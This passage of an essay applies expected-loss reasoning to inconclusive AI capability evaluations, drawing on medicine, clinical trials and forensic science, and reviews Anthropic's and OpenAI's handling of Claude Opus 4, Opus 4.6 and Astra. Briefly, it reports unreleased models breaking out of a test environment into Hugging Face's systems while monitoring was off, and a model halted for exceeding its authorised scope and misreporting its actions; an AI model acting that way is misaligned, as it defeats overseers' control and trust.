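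Arviv and colleagues tried a mixed rule that discarded models clearly below 60 points and measured the others to within 2 points. It discarded 86 models early and used 30% of the questions, compared with 50% for the precision rule alone. But elsewhere in the study, measuring to within 2 points without any cut-off took only about 30% of the questions, so it is unclear how much testing the cut-off saved.

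A precise score is useful if a developer wants to track progress between models, another organisation uses a different loss ratio, or someone later moves the threshold. Stopping as soon as the verdict is settled leaves a rough score for these purposes, and often an exaggerated one. In an extreme example from the lecture notes *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, a person tosses a fair coin, may stop at any time, and receives the proportion of heads so far. Someone who stops after lucky streaks can average over 79%. A developer who stops on a favourable score should therefore publish the stopping rule and the full sequence of results along with the score. If it also needs an accurate score, it can settle the verdict first and then test further to get one.

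## When "inconclusive" is the best verdict

When testing stops with a model still close to the threshold, the loss table includes only two verdicts, and both can have large expected losses. At a score of 42%, clearing the model has an expected loss of 1.10 units, and treating the threshold as crossed has an expected loss of 0.95. An inconclusive verdict is a third permitted outcome with its own stated consequences, such as a further test and temporary protection until the results arrive. It is the best verdict when its expected loss is lower than that of the other two.

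### Adding a third action to the loss table

Suppose an inconclusive verdict has a loss of *d*, whichever side of the threshold the true score is on.

| | True score below the threshold | True score above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | 0 | 20 |
| **Inconclusive** | *d* | *d* |
| **Treat as crossed** | 1 | 0 |

Let *p* be the crossing probability, *C* the loss from a false clearance and *A* the loss from a false alarm. Clearing has an expected loss of *p* × *C*, and treating as crossed has (1 − *p*) × *A*. Comparing each with *d* gives two limits:

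Clear if *p* < *d* / *C*

Treat as crossed if *p* > 1 − *d* / *A*

Between the limits, the best verdict is "inconclusive". There is a middle zone only if the first limit is lower than the second, which requires

*d* < (*C* × *A*) / (*C* + *A*)

In the running example, this maximum is 20/21, or about 0.95 units. It occurs at the break-even probability, where the better of the two original verdicts has its highest expected loss. An inconclusive verdict with a loss above this maximum is never the best choice.

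With *d* = 0.4, the limits are 2% and 60%. The model's crossing probability is 5.5%, which is between them, so the verdict is "inconclusive". The expected loss of this verdict is less than half that of applying the safeguards. For a test of 100 runs with a flat prior, the evaluator clears a model with 39 successes or fewer, treats the threshold as crossed at 52 or more, and returns an inconclusive verdict in between.

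| *d* | Clear below this probability | Treat as crossed above | Inconclusive scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 90% | 37.1% to 56.4% |
| 0.2 | 1% | 80% | 38.4% to 54.2% |
| 0.4 | 2% | 60% | 39.7% to 51.3% |
| 0.6 | 3% | 40% | 40.6% to 48.7% |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 10% | 41.5% to 43.6% |

The lower limit hardly moves, because clearing a model requires strong evidence whatever the alternative. Most of the zone lies above the old decision limit of 41.7%, so the third verdict mainly replaces safeguards the developer would otherwise have applied to a model that probably didn't need them.

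The engineer C. K. Chow analysed the version with equal losses in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which concerns pattern-recognition systems that can reject a doubtful case instead of classifying it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule with a loss of 1 for each error and *c* for each rejection. The system rejects a case when its probability of belonging to either class lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.2, the system classifies a case only when one class has a probability above 80%.

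To apply Chow's rule, an evaluator needs to know only which range the probability falls in. In the running example, anything from 2% to 60% leads to the same verdict, so the evaluator doesn't have to defend the figure of 5.5%. The pessimistic prior considered earlier gave 11%, which doesn't change the verdict. The optimistic one gave 1.8%, which would just clear the model, so allowing an inconclusive verdict reduces arguments about the prior but doesn't end them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities themselves contain errors, and proposes separate limits for each class. An evaluator who suspects weak elicitation has a similar reason to lower the limit for clearance without changing the other limit.

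### What the loss *d* has to include

An inconclusive verdict leads to more testing, which costs money. Until the results arrive, the developer also has to protect the model or accept the risk of leaving it unprotected. The final verdict may still be wrong, so *d* must include the expected loss that remains after the test.

Here is one way to arrive at 0.4 for the model at 42%. Suppose the developer can buy 200 more runs at half the earlier price, for 0.10 units, and the results take one of the 26 weeks the verdict will last. Safeguards during that week add about 0.04 units, because the model probably doesn't need them. After the test, wrong verdicts still have an expected loss of about 0.25 units over the remaining 25 weeks, which brings the total to 0.39.

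The largest item in *d* is also the easiest to forget. A developer who counted only the testing and the week of safeguards would put *d* at 0.14 and the zone at about 38% to 55%. An immediate verdict would be better for many of the models in that zone. With 100 runs at the original price and a month's wait, *d* is 0.57, and "inconclusive" is still the best verdict for this model.

A developer who can't itemise *d* could adapt a method from forensic science. In *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?*, Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues (2019) ask the decision maker to compare the certainty of an inconclusive verdict with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, which here are a correct verdict and a false clearance. Someone who finds the two options equally acceptable when the chance of a false clearance is 2% has a *d* of 0.02 × 20, or 0.4.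 That 2% is also the lower limit of the zone.

Treating *d* as a constant makes sense when a computer passes a doubtful case to a person who can settle it, since the person's time costs about the same whatever the probability. It works less well when the next step is another imperfect test. If a model scores 50%, the constant rule with *d* = 0.4 gives an inconclusive verdict, because applying the safeguards has an expected loss of 0.5. But 100 more runs would rarely change the decision to apply them. The runs would add 0.10 units of loss and leave an expected loss of 0.48, so the real *d* for this model is 0.58 and the developer should apply the safeguards now. When the runs add that much loss, "inconclusive" is the best verdict only for scores from about 39% to 47%, the range in which the extra batch was worth running.

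### Testing and treatment thresholds in medicine

Doctors face the same problem with a patient who may or may not have a disease, and their standard model doesn't assume a constant *d*. In 1975, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described a single treatment threshold, the probability of disease at which a doctor with no further tests available would be indifferent between treating and not treating. They later split it in two, as *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains. The doctor should rule out the disease without a test if its probability is below the testing threshold, and treat without a test if it is above the test-treatment threshold.

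In this example, which uses invented figures, a patient has suspected tuberculosis. Leaving a real case untreated is 9 times as bad as treating a healthy person, so the single treatment threshold is a disease probability of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A test detects 80% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Its cost and discomfort amount to 0.05 units, where one unit is the loss from an unnecessary treatment.

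If the doctor tests first and follows the result, the losses come from missed cases, unnecessary treatments and the test itself. For a patient with a 20% probability of disease:

Expected loss of testing = (0.2 × 0.2 × 9) + (0.8 × 0.05 × 1) + 0.05 = 0.45

| Probability of disease | Don't treat | Test first | Treat | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.99 | Don't treat |
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.95 | Test |
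| 20% | 1.80 | 0.45 | 0.80 | Test |
| 40% | 3.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Treat |

The doctor finds the two thresholds, 1.4% and 33%, by working out where testing has the same expected loss as each alternative. If the test were free and harmless, the thresholds would be 0.7% and 35%, and the doctor could find them more simply by converting the 10% treatment threshold to odds of 1 to 9 and dividing by the test's likelihood ratios. These ratios measure how much each result shifts the odds. A positive result is 0.80/0.05 = 16 times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, and a negative result is 0.20/0.95 = 0.21 times as common.

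For the patient at 20%, a positive result raises the probability to 80% and a negative one lowers it to 5%, so the result determines the treatment. For the patient at 40%, even a negative result leaves a probability of 12%, above the 10% treatment threshold, so the test would be pointless even though this patient's diagnosis is more uncertain. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that the threshold depends on how ill the patient is, because withholding treatment does more harm to sicker patients. It also notes that researchers haven't agreed on the best way to determine the threshold.

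According to *The threshold model revisited*, few clinicians use the model at the bedside, and they tend to act at probabilities above or below the ones it recommends. Guideline writers, however, have found a use for it. In *Application of GRADE*, the organisers asked a panel on cow's milk allergy to state its testing and treatment thresholds, so that they could judge how accurate a test had to be to move a patient past one of them. Before paying for a capability test, evaluators could likewise judge how accurate it would have to be to change their decision.

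### Clinical trials with three outcomes

Some phase II trials, which look for early signs that a drug works, are designed to allow an inconclusive result. *Gemcitabine and Irinotecan as First-Line Therapy for Carcinoma of Unknown Primary* describes a trial of two drugs for cancers whose original site doctors can't find. The researchers wanted to know whether the response rate was at least 40%, which would be promising, or at most 20%. They planned to stop if 2 or fewer of the first 13 patients responded, and otherwise to continue to 25 patients. Six or fewer responses would then mean "not promising", 8 or more would mean "promising", and exactly 7 would be inconclusive.

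The middle zone is very narrow. By the binomial formula, the trial is inconclusive about 9% of the time if the true response rate is 20% and 7% of the time if it is 40%. For rates in between, the probability is at most about 15%.

The protocol for the *Amantadine for NeuroenhaNcement in acutE patients Study* also aims to distinguish success rates of 20% and 40%, but allows only two outcomes. It needs 43 patients, at least 13 of whom must improve for the treatment to pass. The cancer trial needs 18 fewer patients largely because it allows a 10% chance of passing a treatment that succeeds only 20% of the time, while the amantadine trial allows 5%. The third outcome doesn't explain the difference, because counting 7 responses as a failure would have left the cancer trial with two outcomes, the same 25 patients and the same chance of finding the drugs promising.

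*Three-outcome designs for external pilot trials with progression criteria* compares the two kinds of design for the small trials that researchers run before a large one. Three-outcome designs were no more efficient, and sometimes needed considerably larger samples to achieve the same error rates. But they let researchers consider other evidence and consult other people when a result is borderline, or adjust the treatment before the main trial.

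In the running example, an evaluator with a single limit at 41.7% clears a model with a true score of 35% in about 91% of batches of 100 runs. With *d* = 0.4, the limit for clearance falls to 39.7%, and the evaluator clears the same model in only 83% of batches. Getting back to 91% takes about 125 runs per batch. A developer who adds a third verdict without enlarging the test should therefore expect to clear fewer of the models that deserve it.

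### The dispute over inconclusive findings in forensic science

Forensic examiners have used "inconclusive" as a third verdict for decades, and people have long argued about how it affects their error rates. A firearms examiner compares marks on two bullets and reports an identification (the same gun fired both), an elimination (different guns did) or an inconclusive finding. Researchers measure accuracy by giving examiners bullets of known origin. The largest such study of American firearms examiners is *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022). In 8,640 comparisons by 173 volunteers, it put the rate of false identifications at 0.656% for bullets and 0.933% for cartridge cases. But the volunteers called well over 40% of the comparisons inconclusive, as *A call for open science in forensics* points out, and the study counted none of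 these as errors.

Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that some inconclusive findings in forensic science should count as errors. Otherwise, an examiner could get a perfect score by calling every comparison inconclusive. An unjustified inconclusive finding can also neutralise evidence that would have helped the prosecution or the defence. Dror and Scurich proposed that a panel of independent experts, or the majority of a study's participants, should decide which comparisons contain enough information for a definite answer. An examiner who reported "inconclusive" on one of those would be wrong.

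Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2021), in *Forensic science and the principle of excluded middle*, accept that examiners can misuse "inconclusive" to improve their scores, but deny that this makes it an error. In their view, an error is a mismatch between what an examiner asserts and what is true, and an examiner who reports "inconclusive" has asserted neither possibility. They also object to letting a majority define the right answer. If most examiners found a comparison inconclusive, one who correctly identified the gun would be marked wrong. Dror and Scurich accept that consequence because they judge a conclusion by whether the examiner had a justified basis for it.

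Biedermann and colleagues use a gamble to explain why "inconclusive" should be an available verdict. They assume that false identifications and false exclusions are equally bad, and they value a correct answer at 1 and a wrong one at 0. On this scale, "inconclusive" is the best choice for some comparisons unless its value is below 0.5. Someone who valued it that low would sometimes prefer a gamble with a more than even chance of a false identification to a verdict of "inconclusive", and Biedermann and colleagues find it hard to imagine a criminal case in which that would be defensible. Chow's rule gives the same threshold, since a value below 0.5 is a loss above 0.5.

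A 2023 proficiency test provides evidence for both camps. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, report that examiners compared four bullets with samples from a known gun, which had fired none of the four. One bullet was easy to eliminate. On the other three, 19% of the answers were false identifications, about half were inconclusive and a third were correct eliminations. The organisers accepted "inconclusive" as correct because it was the most common answer, and Dror and Scurich object to this kind of generosity. However, one examiner had planned to report "inconclusive", wrongly believed that the laboratory no longer allowed it, and gave the nearest definite answer instead. Abolishing the verdict would force every unsure examiner to do the same.

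Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, separate two questions that the dispute conflates, whether a finding is correct and whether it is appropriate. Correctness depends on the truth, and an inconclusive finding is neither correct nor incorrect. Appropriateness depends on whether the examiner followed a stated method, so "inconclusive" is inappropriate if the method's criteria for an identification were met. This seems the most useful answer for capability thresholds, because an evaluator can state the criteria as numbers. For example, an evaluator can check whether a crossing probability of 5.5% lies between 2% and 60% without polling experts.

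### How error rates can hide inconclusive verdicts

In *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, Luby and Kadane (2025) recalculated the error rates in Monson and colleagues' study. The table shows their results for bullets from different guns, among examiners who were willing to eliminate a gun because of fine differences in the marks.

| Treatment of inconclusive findings | Error rate |
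|---|---|
| Count as correct | 0.8% |
| Leave out | 1.8% |
| Count as half an error | 30% |
| Count as errors | 58% |

They note that, under FDA guidance on diagnostic tests, the first and last of these methods in effect serve as lower and upper bounds. The bounds are so far apart that we can learn little from them about the examiners' accuracy.

To narrow the range, Luby and Kadane look at who gave the inconclusive answers. The cause is the examiners if two out of eight call everything inconclusive and the other six never do, but it is the item if all eight call the same one inconclusive and agree that the rest are clear. Luby and Kadane estimate how much of the variation comes from examiners and how much from items, and count only the examiners' share as failures. For the bullets in the table, that share was 87% and the failure rate was 51%. In another study, of fingerprints from different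 people, the share was 20% and the failure rate was 4%, compared with a reported error rate of 0.1%. Biedermann (2026), in *‘Inconclusives’*, welcomes the method but doubts that courts will know what to do with a "failure rate" alongside an error rate, and prefers to treat an examiner's proportion of inconclusive findings as a measure of assertiveness.

Leaving inconclusive findings out of an error rate raises it when researchers had been counting them as correct. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, found that it changed the rate of false matches in a handwriting study from 3.1% to 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that they hadn't counted inconclusive findings as correct, and that the higher figure was one of many rates they had reported. But even the higher figure covers only the comparisons that examiners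 felt able to decide. *How to make better forensic decisions* explains that the option to answer "inconclusive" removes the cases where noise is most likely to cause a mistake, so the remaining results make examiners look more accurate than they are.

The same thing would happen with capability thresholds. The next table shows how often a test of 100 runs leads to each verdict when *d* = 0.4.

| True score | Clear | Inconclusive | Treat as crossed |
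|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| 40% | 46% | 53% | 1% |
| 45% | 13% | 77% | 10% |
| 52% | 1% | 45% | 54% |
| 60% | 0% | 4% | 96% |

For a model with a true score of 52%, the rate of false clearances is 0.6%, or 1.1% if the developer excludes inconclusive verdicts from the calculation. But if the developer also releases models without safeguards after inconclusive verdicts, this model will be released without them 46% of the time. Readers can therefore learn little from an error rate unless they also know how many verdicts were inconclusive and what the developer did with those models.

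Swofford and colleagues recommend publishing the full table of how often a method gives each verdict for each true state, because no pair of error rates can replace it. In one of their examples, two methods both have error rates of 1%. The first returns "inconclusive" for 10% of matching pairs and 40% of non-matching pairs, and the second has those percentages reversed. An inconclusive result is so evidence against a match under the first method and for a match under the second.

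### Stopping people from using it to avoid a decision

Critics of a third verdict worry that people will choose it to escape blame, and there is some evidence that they do. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports that a laboratory in Houston slipped mock evidence into its examiners' normal work. When examiners realised that a case was a test, they were 43.5% more likely to call it inconclusive. In surveys, firearms examiners put their inconclusive rate in ordinary casework at about 20%, while in studies it has exceeded 50%. The Houston finding rests on 11 examiners in one laboratory, other researchers dispute it, and the journal that published it is investigating their concerns. Still, one would expect people to choose "inconclusive" more often when they know that a wrong answer will count against them and an inconclusive one won't.

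A developer has a stronger motive than an examiner to report an inconclusive verdict if doing so lets it postpone expensive safeguards. The remedy is to ensure that misusing the verdict leaves the developer worse off, which requires four conditions.

The first is to fix the limits before the test, as the cancer researchers did with their 7 responses. A developer who calls a model inconclusive after 55 successes in 100 runs has then clearly broken its own rule. The number of runs should also be set in advance, because a developer can otherwise get an inconclusive verdict by testing too little. With *d* = 0.4, a model with a true score of 30% gets an inconclusive verdict 80% of the time after 10 runs and 2% of the time after 100.

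An "inconclusive" verdict also needs a default action that takes effect automatically while the question is open. Without one, whatever was happening before usually continues, which amounts to clearance for a model already in use. If the default is some form of protection, a developer who believes its model is safe has a reason to finish the tests quickly.

A deadline limits the expected loss from waiting. For the model at 42%, each month with full safeguards adds about 0.16 units of expected loss, and each month without them adds about 0.18. After six months, the developer has lost as much as it would have by choosing one of the original verdicts at the start, and has also paid for the testing. At the deadline, "inconclusive" should no longer be an option. The developer should clear the model if its crossing probability is below the break-even 4.8% and otherwise treat the threshold as crossed.

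Finally, developers should publish how often they return inconclusive verdicts, including those from routine assessments, since the Houston results suggest that people behave differently in a showcase study. A high rate doesn't prove evasion, because the table above shows that an honest evaluator will return an inconclusive verdict about three times in four for a model at 45%. But an evaluator who reports the same rate for models that score around 30% either runs tests that are too small or isn't following the published limits.

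*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes limiting the share of cases a classifier can leave undecided when nobody knows how serious each kind of error is. Such a limit is reasonable for a system that sorts thousands of similar items. But a developer may assess only a few models a year, and if several are close to the threshold, a limit on inconclusive verdicts would force it to guess.

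## Provisional safeguards while testing continues

When test results are inconclusive, the developer has to decide what to do with the model until more results arrive. It can leave the model unprotected, keep it out of use, or apply provisional safeguards, which it will later confirm, change or remove. Anthropic and OpenAI have faced this choice with several models since May 2025, and the running example helps in judging what they did.

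### Four courses for a model at 42%

Suppose another 100 runs would add 0.10 units of loss and take up one of the six months that a verdict lasts. After a first score of 42%, the developer can clear the model now, treat the threshold as permanently crossed, hold the model back while testing further, or release it with provisional safeguards while testing further.

The expected loss from holding the model back depends on how much people gain from using it. Suppose they gain 1 unit a month without safeguards, and safeguards reduce that by a sixth, to 0.83. Holding the model back for a month then loses 1 unit if it is below the threshold and 0.83 if it is above, or 0.99 on average. The table gives expected losses over six months.

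| Course | Testing | First month | Other five months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear now | 0 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| Treat as crossed permanently | 0 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Hold back and test | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 1.40 |
| Provisional safeguards and test | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.57 |

The small mismatch in the first row is due to rounding. Provisional safeguards have the lowest expected loss by a wide margin. Their advantage over permanent safeguards comes entirely from the test, since the two options are identical for the first month.

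A permanent verdict will outlast the six months. If people use the model for two years, the expected loss is 4.4 units for clearing it now, 3.8 for permanent safeguards, and 2.5 for holding it back while testing. Holding it back now beats both immediate verdicts because a month without the model is a small loss compared with two years of a wrong decision. Provisional safeguards are still best, at 1.7.

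These figures assume that safeguards stop all the harm. If they don't, holding back can be the better way to wait. An unguarded model above the threshold does 21 units of harm in six months, or 3.5 a month, and holding back loses 0.83 units a month more than guarding. Holding back is therefore better when

Crossing probability × share of harm the safeguards miss × 3.5 > 0.83

At a crossing probability of 5.5% this never happens, even if the safeguards are useless. At 50% it happens when the safeguards miss about half the harm, and at 95% when they miss a quarter. OpenAI held a model back in late September 2026, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. The concerns were about the model's behaviour rather than a capability threshold. They were whether it stayed within its authorised scope and accurately reported what it had done.

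### Whether to guard the model in the meantime

Suppose the developer has decided to release the model and test it. Testing costs the same and produces the same information whether or not the model has safeguards, so only the losses during the wait differ. Let *t* be the wait as a share of the verdict's life, *p* the crossing probability, and *C* and *A* the losses from a false clearance and a false alarm. If harms and safeguard costs both build up evenly over time:

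Expected loss of waiting without safeguards = *t* × *p* × *C*

Expected loss of waiting with safeguards = *t* × (1 − *p*) × *A*

Provisional safeguards have the lower expected loss when *p* × *C* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *A*. The length of the test, *t*, cancels from both sides, so the rule is the same as the one for the verdict, with the same break-even probability of 4.8%. The test's length affects whether the test is worth running, but not whether to apply safeguards while it runs.

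The developer should therefore guard the model at 42% during the test. At 41%, the expected loss over a month is 0.12 units without safeguards and 0.16 with them, so the developer should leave them off while it tests. Under these assumptions, a developer who would leave a model unguarded for six months has no reason to guard it for one, though leaving it unguarded may look reckless.

Set-up costs make safeguards harder to justify for a short wait. Suppose building the safeguards takes 0.3 of the 1 unit and running them takes the other 0.7. Over a one-month wait, most of the cost then comes at the start, and the developer may later find that the spending was unnecessary. The break-even probability for the month rises to roughly 10%, so the model at 42% would go unguarded until the results came in.

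A developer that has already built the safeguards for some other reason pays only their running costs. Its break-even probability is 3.3%, so it should guard even the model at 41%. Building safeguards before any model needs them therefore lowers the cost of guarding a model later.

### When the harm can't be undone

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the choice between preserving a natural area and building on it, when building can't be undone. Someone who waits can still build later. If better information about the costs and benefits is on its way, comparing the average benefits on today's evidence favours building too often, even for someone who is risk-neutral. Waiting has an extra value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value, because only those who have waited can act on what they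 learn.

Publishing a model's weights is the AI case closest to building on the land. For a model at 41%, if the developer can reverse the release, testing the model while it is released unguarded is slightly better than guarding it during the test, with an expected loss of 0.46 units against 0.50. If the release is irreversible, the earlier calculation favours guarding and testing. This adds 0.14 units of expected loss over the month, including the cost of the runs, but preserves a chance to correct the verdict that is worth 0.35 units.

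This lowers the score at which immediate release makes sense. For a reversible release, the decision limit was 41.7%. For published weights, immediate release and continued testing under safeguards are equally good at a score of about 40%, where the crossing probability is 2.3%. If the published model stays in circulation for two years, the limit is about 38%, where the crossing probability is 0.8%.

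Most developers of the strongest models keep the weights private, so they can still add a filter after a test goes badly, but they can't recall stolen weights. Suppose the possibility of theft makes each unguarded month five times as bad, because a thief keeps the model after the month ends. The loss ratio is then 100, and the break-even probability is 1%. A developer could reasonably apply strict security to a model now and add filters on its answers later.

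One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability is that its harm would be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy. The assumption that harm builds up evenly is therefore weakest for the capabilities that have thresholds, and the 4.8% from the simple calculation is probably too high for them.

Spending on precautions can be irreversible too. Economists who applied Arrow and Fisher's reasoning to climate change noticed that money spent on pollution controls is hard to recover, just as climate damage is hard to repair, so waiting for information can also be a reason to spend less now. The same is true of the set-up costs above. The irreversible harm from a dangerous capability will usually be much larger than these costs, but a developer should count both.

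### Health systems that adopt while a trial continues

Health services often let patients have a promising treatment while researchers are still collecting evidence. England's Cancer Drugs Fund has done this since 2016, paying for some new cancer drugs for a limited period before NICE decides whether the health service should fund them routinely. Early access makes sense when the main loss from waiting falls on patients who go without the treatment, and when the service can stop paying if the results are disappointing. Where approval would be hard to reverse, Claxton and colleagues prefer to restrict the treatment to patients in a trial.

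Provisional safeguards fall between these two arrangements, giving users the model with one ability restricted. Testing after release is also easier for an AI developer than for a health service. Once every patient can get a drug, few will volunteer for a trial in which they might receive a placebo, but evaluators can keep testing a version of the model without safeguards after the guarded version is on sale. OpenAI's framework calls for capability tests on a version that almost never refuses.

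Health systems have found it harder to stop paying for a treatment than to start. In 2002 the UK's health service began paying for several multiple sclerosis drugs that NICE had judged poor value. Researchers would follow the patients for ten years, and the makers would cut their prices if patients did worse than an agreed target. The first results, in 2009, fell short of the target, but the scheme's scientific advisers thought it too early to change the prices. Later results were better, so the advisers may have been right. Still, the pricing rule had no effect the first time results missed the target, because it needed a committee to agree.

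### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, the stricter of the two sets of protections it had used by then. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The evidence suggested that Claude Opus 4 was closer to the threshold than earlier models, but didn't settle whether the model had crossed it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, including acquiring viruses. Some outside experts who tried to draw out dangerous help found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model tested at the same time,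 improved more modestly and didn't come near the threshold.

Anthropic had decided on the safeguards before it had this evidence. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, which it judged sufficiently far below the threshold, it decided to apply them to its next most advanced model whether or not it had shown they were needed. It wanted to be ready in time and to start finding faults in the safeguards early. This was sensible by the reasoning about set-up costs, because once the company had built the filters, using them on a model that might not need them was relatively cheap.

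The interim measures were meant to prevent misuse of the model and theft of its weights. To prevent misuse, Anthropic used classifiers, models that screen questions and answers, to block a narrow range of material, at first only on biological weapons. It also used slower monitoring, rewards for people who reported ways around the classifiers, and exemptions for vetted users with a legitimate need. To prevent theft, it used more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, copying them out would take a long time, which gives the company a chance to notice.

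Anthropic expected the classifiers to add only "moderate" computing costs and acknowledged that they would sometimes block legitimate questions. It gave no figures for the added costs, the frequency of mistaken blocks, or the harm it hoped to prevent.

Anthropic said it would continue evaluating Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. It set no date for deciding and no score at which it would remove the protections. The follow-up evidence included the laboratory trial described earlier, which was also inconclusive. Neither Anthropic's account of February 2026 nor its log of policy changes up to May 2026 contains a final verdict on Opus 4. By then a verdict would have made little practical difference, because the company already protected every model at roughly that level or above.

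### Claude Opus 4.6 and the "zone of ambiguity"

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below a different threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. If the model had crossed it, the company would have had to make a written case identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how it had reduced them. Anthropic added that ruling out this ability with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like.

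Besides relying on those judgements, Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 on the day it announced the determination. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. In effect, the company cleared Opus 4.6 but still did much of the paperwork that crossing the threshold would have required.

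Expected-loss reasoning can justify applying a partial safeguard even to a model the developer clears. A partial safeguard has its own break-even probability, which is its cost divided by the harm it would prevent. In the running example, if a measure costs 0.1 units and prevents a quarter of the 21 units of harm, it is worth applying above a crossing probability of 1.9%. A developer should then clear the model at 41%, whose crossing probability is 3.6%, and also apply the measure. When the safeguard is a report, the harm it prevents is hard to estimate. Writing the report prevents some harm if it leads staff to find and fix a weakness, and very little otherwise.

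The announcement included no loss figures, no numerical limit and no date for a further test of the threshold. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. In explaining the change, it wrote that fixed capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, and gave biological risk as an example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't a strong argument that the risk was high either.

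When a test becomes too easy, passing it is only weak evidence that a model has crossed the threshold. Suppose 95% of models above the threshold would pass, but so would 80% of models below it. A pass multiplies the odds of a crossing by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, so an evaluator who started at 30% would end at 34%. Repeating the test wouldn't help much, since a model that passes once will probably pass again for the same reasons. More runs can reduce the uncertainty about a model at 42%, but getting out of the zone of ambiguity takes a harder test or a different kind of evidence.

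In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that the policy's new threshold for automated research meant AI doubling the pace of overall progress in AI capabilities, after readers noted that the wording could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. Progress depends on computing power as well as researchers, so Anthropic's reading is probably harder to meet. The company said that the clarification didn't significantly change the policy and that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit. In May it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and refined its rules for updating the risk assessment of a single model between regular reports. The current version dates from July. The February verdict and later ones may therefore rest on different thresholds.

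### Astra

OpenAI moved much faster. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

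Besides the pause and the extra monitoring, OpenAI isolated its test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption of the model's weights. It also planned for government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the administration about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

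The measures combined two of the four courses of action. OpenAI used Astra internally where its controls were good enough and held back the rest of the work. The inequality above supports this division when the probability of crossing the threshold is high and the quality of the safeguards is unknown.

OpenAI had a recent reason to doubt its safeguards, because other unreleased models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring wasn't running at the time because the company had underestimated what the models could do. The monitoring examines every token and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It has covered all of Astra's work with tools since 7 August.

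OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for about two weeks. On 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold, as were many Astra and cybersecurity projects, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The pauses were partly a response to the Hugging Face breach, so not all of the delay can be attributed to uncertainty about Astra.

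Most of the follow-up tests were new kinds of test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. It then built a test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

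On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, 25 days after saying that it couldn't rule this out. Twenty tasks are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, since the standard error near 50% would be 11 percentage points, but the verdict didn't depend on a rate. When a threshold depends on whether a model can do something, one well-documented success is much stronger evidence than one failure. OpenAI still had to judge whether a browser and an operating system were enough to represent "many" critical systems. It thought they were, though a developer that wanted a different answer could have disputed this for months.

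OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, once its new requirements were in place. Four days later, it announced that Astra had crossed the threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release, so the finding never triggered the required halt. If the interim controls were as strong as OpenAI says, this did no harm and was probably the best use of the 25 days. But a less careful company could use the same sequence to delay an unwelcome finding until it no longer had consequences.

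OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company released the model first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers. It restricted the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers.

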